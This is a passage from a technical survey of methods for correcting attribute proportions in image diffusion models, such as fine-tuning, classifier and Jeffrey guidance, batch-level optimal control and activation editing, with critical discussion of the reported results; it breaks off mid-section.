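In practice, fine-tuning only approximates this. The image test used a class-conditional normalizing flow that generates animal pictures. Its "wildlife" class had 36% lions and less than 7% foxes and wolves combined, and the target was one sixth for each of six animals. To match the target, 31% of the images would have had to show a different animal before fine-tuning, and 10% afterwards. FID (lower is better) rose from 15.9 to 21.0, even though it was measured against a balanced reference set. About 8% of the new images showed animals from outside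 the class, and some blended two species. The reward version stayed close to the original model and didn't fix the proportions. Rejection sampling would have needed about five draws per image, or somewhat more, and would have added no new artefacts, so fine-tuning would be worthwhile here only for a large number of images.

Rare groups are even harder to correct. In simulations with a one-dimensional diffusion model, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the frequency of a small cluster, using batches of 100. They removed 80 to 90% of the error when the cluster held 1% of the samples, but only about half at 0.1%, where most batches contain no members of the cluster. They also mention a 2024 method by Shen and colleagues that uses optimal transport to balance classes in diffusion models, and a 2026 method by Khalafi and colleagues that resembles the first version of Smith and colleagues' method.

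### Adding a label input

Fine-tuning can also give the model the input it lacks. A diffusion network already converts the noise level into a vector that its layers read. One can add a learned vector for each attribute value to it and continue training with the usual loss, now with the label $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon(x_t, t, a)\big\rVert^2$$

If the new vectors start at zero, the network initially behaves exactly as before and changes gradually. Leaving the label out of some training examples preserves the unconditional prediction and makes classifier-free guidance possible. The operator then draws $a$ from $p^*(a)$ and asks for a face with that value, as with a text-to-image model. Each sample needs only one run, and changing the target distribution requires no new training.

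This mainly needs labelled images, either from the original training set or from the generator itself. If 3% of faces have glasses, finding 1,000 of them by hand means looking through about 33,000 images. A classifier can do the labelling instead, but the model then learns the classifier's mistakes. If a quarter of the "glasses" labels are wrong, about a quarter of the faces generated with that label will have no glasses. The added vectors are tiny, but most of the network probably has to train along with them, because its layers have learned to use that signal only as a noise level. This should still take much less computation than training from scratch.

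Direct evidence is scarce. The closest test is in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, which trained a BigGAN from scratch with a label for each image's source dataset, then generated images using the "reference" label. Weighted training gave an FD 25.0% lower on average than this model's when the biased set had 90% women, but only 4.4% lower for gender and hair colour together. The paper attributes the labelled model's weaker results to the label carrying too little information. Both datasets contained men and women, so the network had to learn the difference from their proportions alone. A label for gender itself would be much more informative, so the result is only weak evidence against this approach.

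## Steering the sampler with an attribute classifier

Rejection sampling discards faces after the sampler has finished them. A diffusion sampler takes many steps, so an operator can also nudge each step towards a wanted attribute. The standard way to compute the nudge is classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* to generate images of a chosen class.

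To control proportions with it, one draws an attribute value $a$ for each sample from $p^*(a)$ and pushes the sample towards that value. The model's own score lacks only the term $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(a \mid x_t)$ from Bayes' rule, and a classifier can supply it. With a strength $\lambda$, the guided score is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(a \mid x_t)$$

The sampler works with predicted noise, so in practice one replaces the prediction $\epsilon(x_t,t)$ by

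$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,t) - \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(a\mid x_t)$$

and leaves the rest of the loop alone.

Bayes' rule calls for $\lambda = 1$, but people typically use larger values, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). The sampler then targets a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(a\mid x)^\lambda$, which favours faces the classifier labels with high confidence and makes borderline faces rare. If the classifier gives one face a 0.9 probability of being male and another 0.6, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.5 at $\lambda = 1$ and 3.4 at $\lambda = 3$. Dhariwal and Nichol describe their method as trading diversity for fidelity, which is a drawback for an operator who wants to preserve the variety within each group.

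Random assignment also changes more faces than necessary. Suppose a generator produces 30% men and the target is 50%. A fair coin assigns "man" to half of the starting points that would have led to women (35% of all samples) and "woman" to half of those that would have led to men (15%). If steering always succeeds, half of all faces change gender, although changing 20% would have been enough.

### Noisy images and blurred estimates

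The formula applies the classifier to $x_t$, a noisy image, but an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs. Ho and Salimans note that one generally can't plug in a ready-made classifier for this reason. One remedy is to train a classifier on noisy images, with the noise level as an extra input. This requires labelled photographs and a separate training run.

The other remedy is to give an ordinary classifier the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$. The gradient then has to pass back through the diffusion network:

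$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(a\mid\hat x_0) = \Big(\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p(a\mid \hat x_0)$$

This avoids training on noisy images but makes each step slower, and it answers a slightly different question. The correct probability is an average of the classifier's verdicts over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$:

$$p(a \mid x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(a \mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

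The shortcut averages the images first and then classifies the result. If four in ten of the possible faces are men, the correct probability of "man" is 0.4. But the classifier may return almost any value for a blend of all ten, because its training data included no such images.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid the shortcut in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*. They run the sampler to the end several times from each noisy sample, using fresh noise each time, then evaluate the finished samples and estimate the correction from the average. When the aim is to match a target distribution, they estimate the probability that the noisy sample, once finished, would be accepted by rejection sampling, and the correction steers towards noisy samples that are more likely to be accepted. The correction requires no gradient from the classifier, so any program that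 returns labels would work.

The basic version takes about 50,000 network evaluations per sample with 100 steps and ten trial runs at each. Rejection sampling takes 167 per kept face if it needs 1.67 draws on average. Zhu and colleagues report that their refined version samples about as efficiently as the original model, but they tested it on reinforcement-learning tasks, not faces.

Any method that follows a classifier's gradient may also change the classifier's output without making the face look different to people. Ho and Salimans point out that guidance resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an image to produce this effect. Counting the results with the same classifier would not reveal the problem.

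### Jeffrey guidance

Jeffrey guidance needs no assignment. Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues developed it in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* from a rule that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1957 for revising beliefs. Sometimes evidence changes the probabilities of several possibilities without singling out one of them. Jeffrey's rule replaces the old probabilities $p(a)$ with the new ones and keeps everything that was conditional on $a$:

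$$p^*(x,a) = p(x\mid a)\,p^*(a)$$

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one value gets probability 1. Summing over $a$ gives the ideal distribution for debiasing, and Bayes' rule turns it into a reweighted version of the original:

$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p^*(a)\,\frac{p(a\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(a)} = p(x)\sum_a \rho(a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the density ratio. The same algebra holds for noisy images, because the noise depends only on the clean image. Taking logarithms and gradients gives the exact guided score:

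$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p^*(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log\sum_a \rho(a)\,p(a\mid x_t)$$

Jeffrey guidance uses this formula with two changes. It replaces $p(a\mid x_t)$ with the ordinary classifier's output $p(a\mid\hat x_0)$ and multiplies the last term by a strength $\lambda$.

Like the reward version of fine-tuning by Smith and colleagues, the formula is applied to each face separately but can still meet a target for the population, because the operator has already measured $p(a)$.

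For two attribute values the new term is easy to examine. Let $r$ be the classifier's probability of "man" and $\ell$ the corresponding log-odds. The push is then a multiple of $\nabla\ell$:

$$\frac{(\rho_m-\rho_w)\,r(1-r)}{\rho_w + (\rho_m-\rho_w)\,r}\;\nabla\ell$$

The table compares this multiple with the one used in ordinary classifier guidance, both at strength 1, for a generator whose output is 29.6% men, with a target of 50%. Positive values mean steering towards "man".

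| Classifier's probability of "man" | Jeffrey guidance | Classifier guidance, assigned "man" | Classifier guidance, assigned "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

Jeffrey guidance never pushes a face towards the group that is already too common. It mostly moves ambiguous faces and leaves clear cases alone, whereas random assignment pushes hardest against the clearest cases. Consistent with this, Jeffrey guidance changed far fewer faces in the sample images than random assignment did.

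Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the method on an unconditional diffusion model of CelebA-HQ portraits. They trained a classifier on 25,000 of the portraits, used it to count men and women among 10,000 unguided samples, and computed the ratios. They then used the same classifier to steer all 100 steps of the sampler.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Share of men: Jeffrey | Share of men: assigned | FD: Jeffrey | FD: assigned | FID: Jeffrey | FID: assigned |
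|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 0.288 | 0.288 | 22.30 | 22.30 |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 31.9% | 0.214 | 0.255 | 21.71 | 22.94 |
| 1 | 41.1% | 39.8% | 0.125 | 0.142 | 21.24 | 22.34 |
| 2 | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.032 | 0.037 | 21.61 | 23.18 |
| 3 | 61.5% | 51.0% | 0.162 | 0.014 | 23.16 | 24.33 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 64.0% | 0.378 | 0.198 | 28.28 | 35.92 |

At strength 2, Jeffrey guidance brought the share of men to 52.2% while FID fell slightly. Random assignment got closer to half, at 51%, but with a worse FID. Jeffrey guidance probably missed an even split only because the tested strengths were too far apart, since a strength somewhat below 2 should give one.

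With random assignment at strength 5, 64% of the faces came out as men, even though the two values were assigned evenly. Even if every face assigned "man" came out as a man, those faces would make up only 50% of the total, so at least 28% of the faces assigned "woman" must also have come out as men. The higher strength made many faces miss their assigned value, and the high FID suggests that it also damaged the images.

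### Why strength 1 falls short

With the exact guided score and a perfect sampler, strength 1 would give 50% men. In the experiment, it raised the share of men from 29.6% to 41.1%, a little over half of the way to 50%. Razafindralambo and colleagues suggest that larger strengths compensate for approximations in their procedure, mainly the use of the blurred estimate.

The two clusters of points from the discussion of when attributes settle (10% around $+2$, 90% around $-2$) show what this approximation can do. Take a target of half and a point at $x=2$, and compare the exact push with the push that comes from classifying the clean estimate:

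| Total variance $v$ | True probability of the minority | Classifier's probability on the clean estimate | Exact push | Push from the clean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.43 | 1.95 |

At the higher noise level, most of the clean points that could have produced $x$ belong to the majority, so their average looks like a fairly typical majority member. The classifier gives the majority a probability close to 1, its output hardly responds to small changes in the input, and the push is only a sixth of what it should be. Later, at the lower noise level, the same point gets a push more than four times as strong as it should be. These errors need not cancel. For the faces they added up to too little guidance, but they may not do so in other cases.

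Raising $\lambda$ can therefore correct the average share without correcting the distribution. At $\lambda = 2$ the guidance no longer follows Jeffrey's rule, and the faces within each group may differ from those the model originally generated. The method also has no feedback, so if the share ends up at 41%, the operator has to notice this in a test batch and adjust $\lambda$. A new target may need another adjustment.

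FID is weak evidence of whether the faces within a group have changed. In another experiment, Razafindralambo and colleagues treated the Inception features that FID compares as the "attribute" and steered their distribution towards that of the training photographs. When they applied guidance only at the very end of the run on FFHQ, FID fell by about a third, from 20.13 to 12.91, but the pictures looked almost the same. The much smaller drop in the gender test, from 22.30 to 21.61, is therefore little evidence of how the images look.

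### Making two attributes independent

Jeffrey's rule can also remove a link between attributes. In CelebA-HQ, the label "Young" goes mostly with women, and the diffusion model reproduces this. The correlation between "Male" and "Young" in its output was −0.541. To make the attributes independent while keeping the overall share of each, one sets the target for every combination to the product of the separate shares:

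$$p^*(a_1,a_2) = p(a_1)\,p(a_2)$$

Razafindralambo and colleagues steered the sampler with a classifier for the four combinations. At guidance strength 3, the correlation was 0.005 and FID had risen from 22.30 to 23.59. The target column below is calculated from the unguided shares.

| | Unguided | Target | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 69.6% | 60.5% | 65.6% | 52.0% |
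| Young men | 12.6% | 21.7% | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Older women | 4.0% | 13.1% | 7.9% | 20.6% |
| Older men | 13.8% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Correlation | −0.541 | 0 | −0.351 | 0.005 |

The correlation is near zero, but the shares of the four groups are still well off the target. The method produced far too many older women, and the share of young faces fell from 82.2% to 71.8%, although it was supposed to stay the same. The paper calls the changes in the overall shares minor. The FD from the target is 0.182 without guidance, 0.116 at strength 1 and 0.119 at strength 3, so tripling the strength removed the correlation without bringing the four groups any closer to their targets overall. An operator with a joint target should measure the distance to that target as well as the correlation.

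The two experiments also report different shares of men for the unguided model, 29.6% in the gender test and 26.4% in this one, with the same FID. This is probably because they used different classifiers. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is larger than the 2.2 points by which Jeffrey guidance missed an even split.

### Optimising a whole batch from start to finish

Luan and colleagues drop the clean-image estimate. Their method runs the sampler to the end, compares the finished batch with the target, and calculates how each earlier step should have differed. This is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics engineers use to find, for example, the thrust that brings a rocket to its destination with the least fuel.

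Number the steps of a deterministic sampler $k = 0, 1, \dots, K$ from noise to image, and let $f$ be the change that the trained model prescribes. The method adds a small perturbation $u_k$, the control:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h_k\,\big[f(x_k,k) + u_k\big]$$

where $h_k$ is the length of the step. For a batch of $M$ images, the controls should minimise

$$\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p^*) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_k h_k\,\lVert u_k^{(i)}\rVert^2, \qquad \hat p(a) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} p\big(a\mid x_K^{(i)}\big)$$

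The first term measures how far the batch's average classifier output is from the target. The second is the control effort, which keeps each image close to what the model would have generated without steering, and $\kappa$ sets its importance.

The calculation starts with all controls at zero and repeats three operations:

1. Forward pass: run the sampler with the current controls and store every intermediate image.
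2. Adjoint pass: compute the gradient $\nu_K$ of the KL term for each finished image, then carry it back through the sampler with $\nu_k = \nu_{k+1} + h_k\,(\partial f/\partial x)^{\top}\nu_{k+1}$. The vector $\nu_k$ measures how a small change to the image at step $k$ would affect the final mismatch.
3. Control update: replace $u_k$ by $\xi u_k - \frac{1-\xi}{\kappa}\,\nu_{k+1}$. With $\xi$ at 0.95 or 0.99, the controls change gradually.

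The updates stop changing the controls when $u_k = -\nu_{k+1}/\kappa$. At that point, the extra effort of a slightly stronger push would cancel out the gain in accuracy. After about ten rounds of updates, a final forward pass generates the images.

The classifier receives only finished images, so the method needs neither a classifier trained on noisy images nor a blurred estimate. Early steps still get guidance because the adjoint pass traces their effect on the finished face. The operator doesn't have to choose a strength for each step by hand, but still has to tune $\kappa$ and $\xi$.

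The gradient of the KL term shows how the images in a batch influence each other:

$$\nabla_{x^{(i)}}\text{KL} = \frac1M\sum_a \log\frac{\hat p(a)}{p^*(a)}\;\nabla_{x^{(i)}}\,p\big(a\mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

In the batch with seven women and three men, and a target of half, the logarithm is 0.34 for women and −0.51 for men. Descending the gradient moves every face away from "woman" and towards "man", and mainly affects those near the classifier's boundary. As the batch approaches an even split, both logarithms go to zero and the push fades. Jeffrey guidance has no such feedback. (Parihar and colleagues also compare a whole batch with its target, but they steer through the bottleneck activations.)

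Because $\hat p$ averages probabilities, ten androgynous faces, each with probability 0.5 of "man", would match the target as well as five clear men and five clear women. The effort term discourages large changes but does not rule out this unwanted solution.

### Results and the particle-guidance baseline

Luan and colleagues compare their method with particle guidance, a 2023 technique by Corso and colleagues that steers all the samples in a batch jointly, originally to make them more diverse. It adds the gradient of a function of the whole batch to each sample's score. Luan and colleagues used the same KL mismatch as this function but computed it from clean-image estimates:

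$$\nabla_{x_t^{(i)}}\log p\big(x_t^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t^{(i)}}\text{KL}(\hat p_t\,\|\,p^*)$$

The two methods therefore pursue the same goal, one with a blurred preview at each step and the other with the finished batch.

The face model was a diffusion model trained on FFHQ and sampled in 25 steps. The targets below are equal shares across three age groups, two genders, four racial groups, and all 24 combinations of these. Each cell gives FD, then FID.

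| Target | Uncorrected | Particle guidance | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25, 50.7 | 0.18, 114.8 | 0.028, 48.6 |
| Gender | 0.052, 50.7 | 0.047, 78.0 | 0.009, 48.4 |
| Race | 0.65, 50.7 | 0.45, 104.4 | 0.038, 45.6 |
| All combinations | 0.308, 46.3 | 0.238, 127.0 | 0.061, 41.3 |

Optimal control came much closer to every target, and FID fell slightly each time. For the 24 combinations, the total variation distance (the share of faces that would have to change group to match the target) fell from 56.6% to 11.2%. Particle guidance reduced the imbalance only modestly and roughly doubled FID for age and race.

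The comparison of image quality is somewhat unfair to particle guidance, because Luan and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best match to the target, without regard to FID. A gentler setting would probably have produced better images but corrected the bias even less. All the FIDs are also high because each comes from only about a thousand images.

The method also handled uneven targets. When the target was a 1:1:4:4 split of the racial groups, with the dominant group reduced to a minority or near-minority, FD fell from 0.84 to 0.075 and FID fell from 51.5 to 46.5. On a flow-matching model that generates faces in a compressed space, the method reduced race FD from 0.66 to 0.026.

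The correction is weaker when the attribute has many values. Luan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by merging the classes into coarser groups and generating 10,240 images for each target. When the target was equal shares, the total variation distance fell from 0.083 to 0.028 with five groups, from 0.132 to 0.069 with 20, and from 0.186 to 0.141 with all 100 classes. Particle guidance increased the distance to 0.287 for the 100 classes and doubled FID, whereas optimal control lowered FID from 15.5 to 12.6. Here the reference sets for FID had the target proportions, so part of that improvement comes from the better balance.

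The evidence is weakest in its scoring, because Luan and colleagues compute FD with the same classifier that steers the images. That classifier was also trained on race labels from another classifier, since FFHQ has none. The method's advantage is probably real, because the sample images show changes to wrinkles and face shapes, and particle guidance did much worse with the same classifier. But a figure of 25% for a group means only that one small network assigns 25% of the faces to it, and people might perceive a different share. A count by an independent classifier or by people would settle this.

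### Batch size and cost

The batch must be large enough for its average to be meaningful. Luan and colleagues used 20 or 24 faces for single attributes and 72 for the 24 combinations, or three per combination. In their tests on CIFAR-100, accuracy improved until the batch reached about five times the number of groups for equal shares, or up to ten times for uneven targets, and then slowly declined.

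Each round consists of a forward pass and an adjoint pass, and differentiating through the network takes two to three times as long as running it. Ten rounds and the final run therefore take about 31 to 41 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, not counting the classifier. On an H200 data-centre graphics card, each CIFAR image took 0.26 seconds in batches of 32 and 0.20 seconds in batches of 256, while memory use rose from 3.9 to 29.5 gigabytes.

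Luan and colleagues did not include rejection sampling among their baselines, but it would take less computation than optimal control unless some group is very rare. Their uncorrected model was about 54% to 46% for gender, so rejection sampling would need 1.1 draws per kept face to equalize the two groups. The two methods take the same computation when rejection sampling needs 35 draws per kept face. For equal shares of four racial groups, it would need that many only if the rarest group made up about 0.7% of the uncorrected output. For the 24 combinations, the rarest would have to make up about 0.12%.

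An operator might still prefer optimal control because it produces a fixed number of images in a predictable time, and each batch comes out close to the target. But rejection sampling with the same classifier leaves the faces within each group as the model made them, which optimal control is not guaranteed to do.

### When guidance for one attribute shifts another

So far the guidance has acted on the attribute whose proportions the operator wants to set. Guidance towards something else, such as a smile, can disturb those proportions too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total deviation from a target into two parts:

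$$q_\lambda(a) - p^*(a) = \underbrace{q_\lambda(a) - q_{\text{ref}}(a)}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{q_{\text{ref}}(a) - p^*(a)}_{\text{model bias}}$$

Here $q_\lambda(a)$ is the share of group $a$ at guidance strength $\lambda$, and $q_{\text{ref}}(a)$ its share at a reference strength. Most debiasing methods reduce the model bias at one guidance strength, and the guidance bias returns when someone changes that strength.

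Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's probability that a face smiles. Guidance at strength $\lambda$ aims to weight each face by $f(x)^\lambda$, so the ratio of women to men becomes

$$\frac{q_\lambda(w)}{q_\lambda(m)} = \frac{p(w)}{p(m)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^\lambda\mid w]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^\lambda\mid m]}$$

Suppose women and men are equally common, and the classifier gives 0.9 to every woman and 0.8 to every man. Raising the strength turns this small difference in confidence into a large imbalance, as the share of women rises from 53% at strength 1 to 64% at strength 5 and 82% at strength 13.

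Strong guidance doesn't always favour the majority. In a test on handwritten digits in two colours, Kim and colleagues steered one diffusion model separately with two classifiers, which were trained on data with opposite links between digit and colour. The colour shares moved in opposite directions, so the classifier determined the direction of the shift.

Their method, StayFair, adds a penalty to the guiding classifier's training loss to push $f$ towards having the same distribution for women and men. If the two distributions are equal, the last factor in the formula equals 1 at every strength. The penalty is computed by matching the classifier's outputs for noisy images of women with those for noisy images of men at similar noise levels, then averaging the differences between matched outputs. The researchers prove that equal distributions preserve the shares in the target distribution of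 guidance. For the images a sampler produces, they prove this only in an idealised Gaussian setting.

StayFair was tested on an unconditional diffusion model of CelebA faces at eight guidance strengths from 0 to 13. With an ordinary classifier, the share of women varied across these strengths by 20.6 percentage points when guiding toward smiling and by 39.2 points when guiding toward blond hair. StayFair reduced these ranges to 3.5 and 12.4 points, and FID against a reference set with matching gender shares improved in both cases. Two established ways of training fairer classifiers left ranges of 11 to 12 points for smiling and 29 to 33 points for blond hair.

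Even perfect guidance would have caused some of the original shift. If most blond people in the training photographs are women, guidance towards blond hair should also raise the share of women. StayFair applies its penalty separately to faces with and without the requested attribute, so by design it leaves this effect in place. That may be why the range for blond hair stayed larger.

The classifier variant suits unconditional models because it changes only the outside classifier. It could help an operator who guides a face model towards eyeglasses and wants the gender shares to stay the same. It won't correct those shares, though, so a model that produces 30% men will still produce roughly 30%. Combining such a classifier with Jeffrey guidance or optimal control seems possible, but the penalty would need some thought, since Jeffrey's rule allows gender to shift when glasses and gender are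 linked. Setting a joint target for both attributes would be more direct.

StayFair also has a variant for text-to-image models, which use classifier-free guidance. This guidance pushes each sample by the difference between the prediction with the prompt and the prediction with a null prompt, so any gender skew in the null prediction pushes the sample in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues correct this by moving the null prompt's embedding along the direction from "female" to "male", or the reverse. On FLUX.2, this cut the average range across occupations from 15.9 to 8.4 points. This variant cannot run on an unconditional model, which has neither a prediction with a prompt nor a null embedding.

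## Editing the generator's internal activations

An image classifier used for guidance must work on noisy images or blurred estimates, and computing its gradient often requires backpropagating through the whole network. Using the U-Net's bottleneck activations, written $h$, avoids much of this difficulty. Any diffusion model with a U-Net computes $h$ at every step, whether or not it takes a prompt. An operator can stop the network halfway, change $h$, and let the second half finish the step from the changed values.

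Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) introduced this kind of editing and named h-space in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. They list four properties that make h-space convenient. Adding the same vector to $h$ produces the same kind of change in different images (homogeneity). A larger multiple of the vector produces a larger change (linearity). Edited images still look realistic (robustness), and a vector has a similar effect at different steps (consistency across timesteps). The method worked on several U-Net designs, with models of portraits, painted faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

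A sampling step uses the predicted noise twice, once to compute the clean-image estimate and once to put noise back. Kwon and colleagues use the changed activations $\tilde h$ only for the estimate:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(\tilde h) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(x_t,t;h)$$

Using the edited noise prediction in both parts of the denoising step would cancel most of the edit. Suppose the edit changes the predicted noise by $\delta$, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$. The part with the clean-image estimate would change by $-0.72\,\delta$ and the other part by $+0.69\,\delta$, so 96% of the edit would cancel within the step. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), an image-editing method, still edits only the clean-image part, and does so only in the early, noisier steps.

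*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports that swapping the bottleneck activations of two generated faces swapped their genders but not their backgrounds. This is encouraging if the goal is to change perceived gender and leave the rest of the picture alone. The paper also finds directions for age, gender and glasses using labels from a classifier, without any text.

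Latent editing is the simplest way to debias with such directions. The operator learns one vector per attribute value, chooses a value for each image, and adds a multiple of the matching vector to $h$.

### Reading attributes with a linear layer

To steer towards a target distribution, the operator also needs to know what the unfinished images are going to show. Parihar and colleagues get this from $h$ with an "attribute distribution predictor", which is a single linear layer for each step. They train it as follows:

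1. They rank CelebA-HQ portraits by CLIP similarity to "a male" and keep the 1,000 most similar and the 1,000 least similar. They do the same for race with "a black person". CLIP was inaccurate for eyeglasses, so there they use the dataset's own labels.
2. They run the deterministic sampler in reverse on each portrait, from image to noise, and record $h$ at 49 steps.
3. They train the linear layer to predict the label from $h$ at each step.

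Training the linear layer takes eight minutes on one graphics card. The layer averaged 92.1% accuracy over the steps. A small convolutional network did slightly worse (90.8%). A multilayer network did better (95.2%), but it had 200 million parameters instead of 3.2 million and took twice as long to guide a batch. With only 500 training images, the linear layer was still over 90% accurate at most steps. An ordinary image classifier that received the clean-image estimate needed far more images to match this accuracy.

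These accuracies may be somewhat inflated, because the portraits for gender and race come from the two ends of a ranking, which leaves out ambiguous faces. Accuracy measured on similar portraits is little evidence of accuracy on ambiguous faces, which are the ones the method mostly changes.

The training images must also resemble the generator's output. When Parihar and colleagues moved to Stable Diffusion, a predictor trained on CelebA-HQ portraits gave no useful guidance, so they had to train a new one on images from Stable Diffusion. For an unconditional model, the safest training set is probably a labelled sample of its own output. If an attribute value is rare, the model must generate many images to produce enough examples of it.

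### Which faces to convert

Once a predictor exists, one can draw an attribute value for each face and steer the face towards it, or steer the batch as a whole. Parihar and colleagues call these sample guidance and distribution guidance, and they ran an experiment to show where sample guidance goes wrong.

They took faces that would have come out as women and sorted them into four equal groups by their distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary. Then they steered all of them towards "man". The two groups nearest the boundary converted cleanly, while the two farther away came out distorted. FID against real photographs of men agreed with this ranking. (The FID evidence is weaker than the pictures, because faces near the boundary probably resembled men more closely to begin with.)

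Their explanation is that the predictor is unreliable early in the run, so guidance starts to work only after some facial features have formed. If a face already has strongly feminine features by then, guidance has to undo and rebuild it in the remaining steps. Random assignment picks faces from all four groups equally often, so about half of the conversions involve faces that convert badly. Batch-level guidance only has to get the total right, and it does so mostly by converting faces from the two nearer groups.

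No explicit rule tells the method to prefer these faces. The preference comes from the gradient. Parihar and colleagues average the predictor's output over the batch to get $\hat p$, measure its chi-square distance $\mathcal L$ from the target, and update every image's activations by

$$\tilde h = h - \gamma\,\nabla_h \mathcal L(\hat p, p^*)$$

where $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. Take a target of half men and the common form of the distance, $\mathcal L = \sum_a (\hat p(a)-p^*(a))^2/p^*(a)$. Let $r_i$ be the predicted probability that face $i$ is a man, and $w$ the difference between the linear layer's weights for "man" and "woman". In a batch of $N$ faces, the update for face $i$ is then

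$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \frac{8\gamma}{N}\Big(\tfrac12 - \hat p_m\Big)\,r_i(1-r_i)\,w$$

where $\hat p_m$ is the predicted share of men in the batch. As in the method of Luan and colleagues, ambiguous faces move farthest (here up to 25 times as far as a face with a 1% probability of being a man), and the push fades as the batch approaches balance. But $w$ is the same for every face, so the method moves all of them along one line, as latent editing does. It differs from latent editing in how it finds the direction and in how far it moves each face.

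Preferring ambiguous faces may over-represent androgynous men if most of the additional men come from faces near the boundary. Ideally, the additional men would look like the men the generator already makes. The usual metrics would hardly detect this problem, and Parihar and colleagues did not measure variety within the groups, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### What batch-level guidance achieved

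The main test used P2, the unconditional model of CelebA-HQ portraits, with 10,000 images per method and attribute. The target was always an even split. Each cell gives FD, then FID against a balanced reference set.

| Method | Gender | Race (two groups) | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.178, 54.6 | 0.334, 60.0 | 0.251, 75.2 |
| Image classifier on the clean-image estimate | 0.127, 48.9 | 0.326, 58.5 | 0.051, 78.6 |
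| Latent editing | 0.001, 37.4 | 0.214, 42.7 | 0.330, 75.0 |
| Sample guidance on $h$ | 0.113, 51.5 | 0.184, 56.5 | 0.118, 57.6 |
| Batch-level guidance on $h$ | 0.049, 50.3 | 0.113, 52.4 | 0.014, 51.8 |

Batch-level guidance beat sample guidance in every column. For gender, it mainly improved the proportions, lowering FD from 0.113 to 0.049 while barely changing FID. For eyeglasses, it also clearly improved FID. On Stable Diffusion, the two methods were almost equal for gender, with FDs of 0.024 and 0.026.

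Latent editing had the best results on gender by both measures. Parihar and colleagues discount this result because some of the edited faces had visible artefacts. Artefacts matter, and FID can miss them, but the evidence for them is a small selection of pictures in a paper that proposes a competing method. The stronger objection is that latent editing did not help with eyeglasses, where FD rose.

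The uncorrected FDs for gender and eyeglasses are the same as those Tiwary and colleagues report, so the doubts about those figures also apply to the corrected ones here. Parihar and colleagues did strengthen the comparison by counting with different classifiers from those that labelled the predictor's training images.

Results at different batch sizes also support steering the batch as a whole. With batches of two, the FD for gender was 0.108 and the FID was 60.1, worse than the uncorrected model's 54.6. A balanced pair needs one man and one woman, so the method often has to convert a face that is far from the boundary. With batches of eight, FD was 0.073 and FID was 49.8. With batches of 25 or more, FD stayed between 0.046 and 0.059 without a clear trend.

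Targets far from the model's own output are harder to reach. For a target of 80% men, FD fell from 0.478 to 0.168, which leaves the share of men 12 percentage points from the target. For a target of 90% Black faces, FD fell from 0.734 to 0.325, which leaves a gap of 23 points. A higher $\gamma$ brings the proportions closer to the target but damages the images.

To debias several attributes at once, Parihar and colleagues add up the guidance from separate predictors. FD for the combinations of gender and race fell from 0.256 to 0.075. Their supplement reports much higher values in further tests, including an FD of 1.444 for an uncorrected model. The Euclidean distance between two distributions can't exceed $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$, so the supplement's values must be on a different scale and can be compared only with each other.

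The method takes little compute because the gradient passes through one linear layer. Parihar and colleagues found it seven times faster than guidance with an image classifier on the clean-image estimate. The supplement *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion* reports 2.85 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion with this guidance and 1.78 without, after about three hours of preparation for each attribute. On these figures, rejection sampling would be about as fast when it needs 1.6 draws per kept face. An even gender split from a model that generates 30% men takes close to that many draws, so activation editing may save little time for gender alone. If 3% of generated faces have eyeglasses, an even split takes 17 draws per kept face, and activation editing would be about ten times faster.

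### Changing selected features

Moving $h$ along a single direction may change more than the intended attribute, partly because individual activations tend to contribute to several unrelated properties of the image. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) introduces DiffLens, a three-stage method meant to separate these properties before editing.

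The first stage trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set and then reconstructs them:

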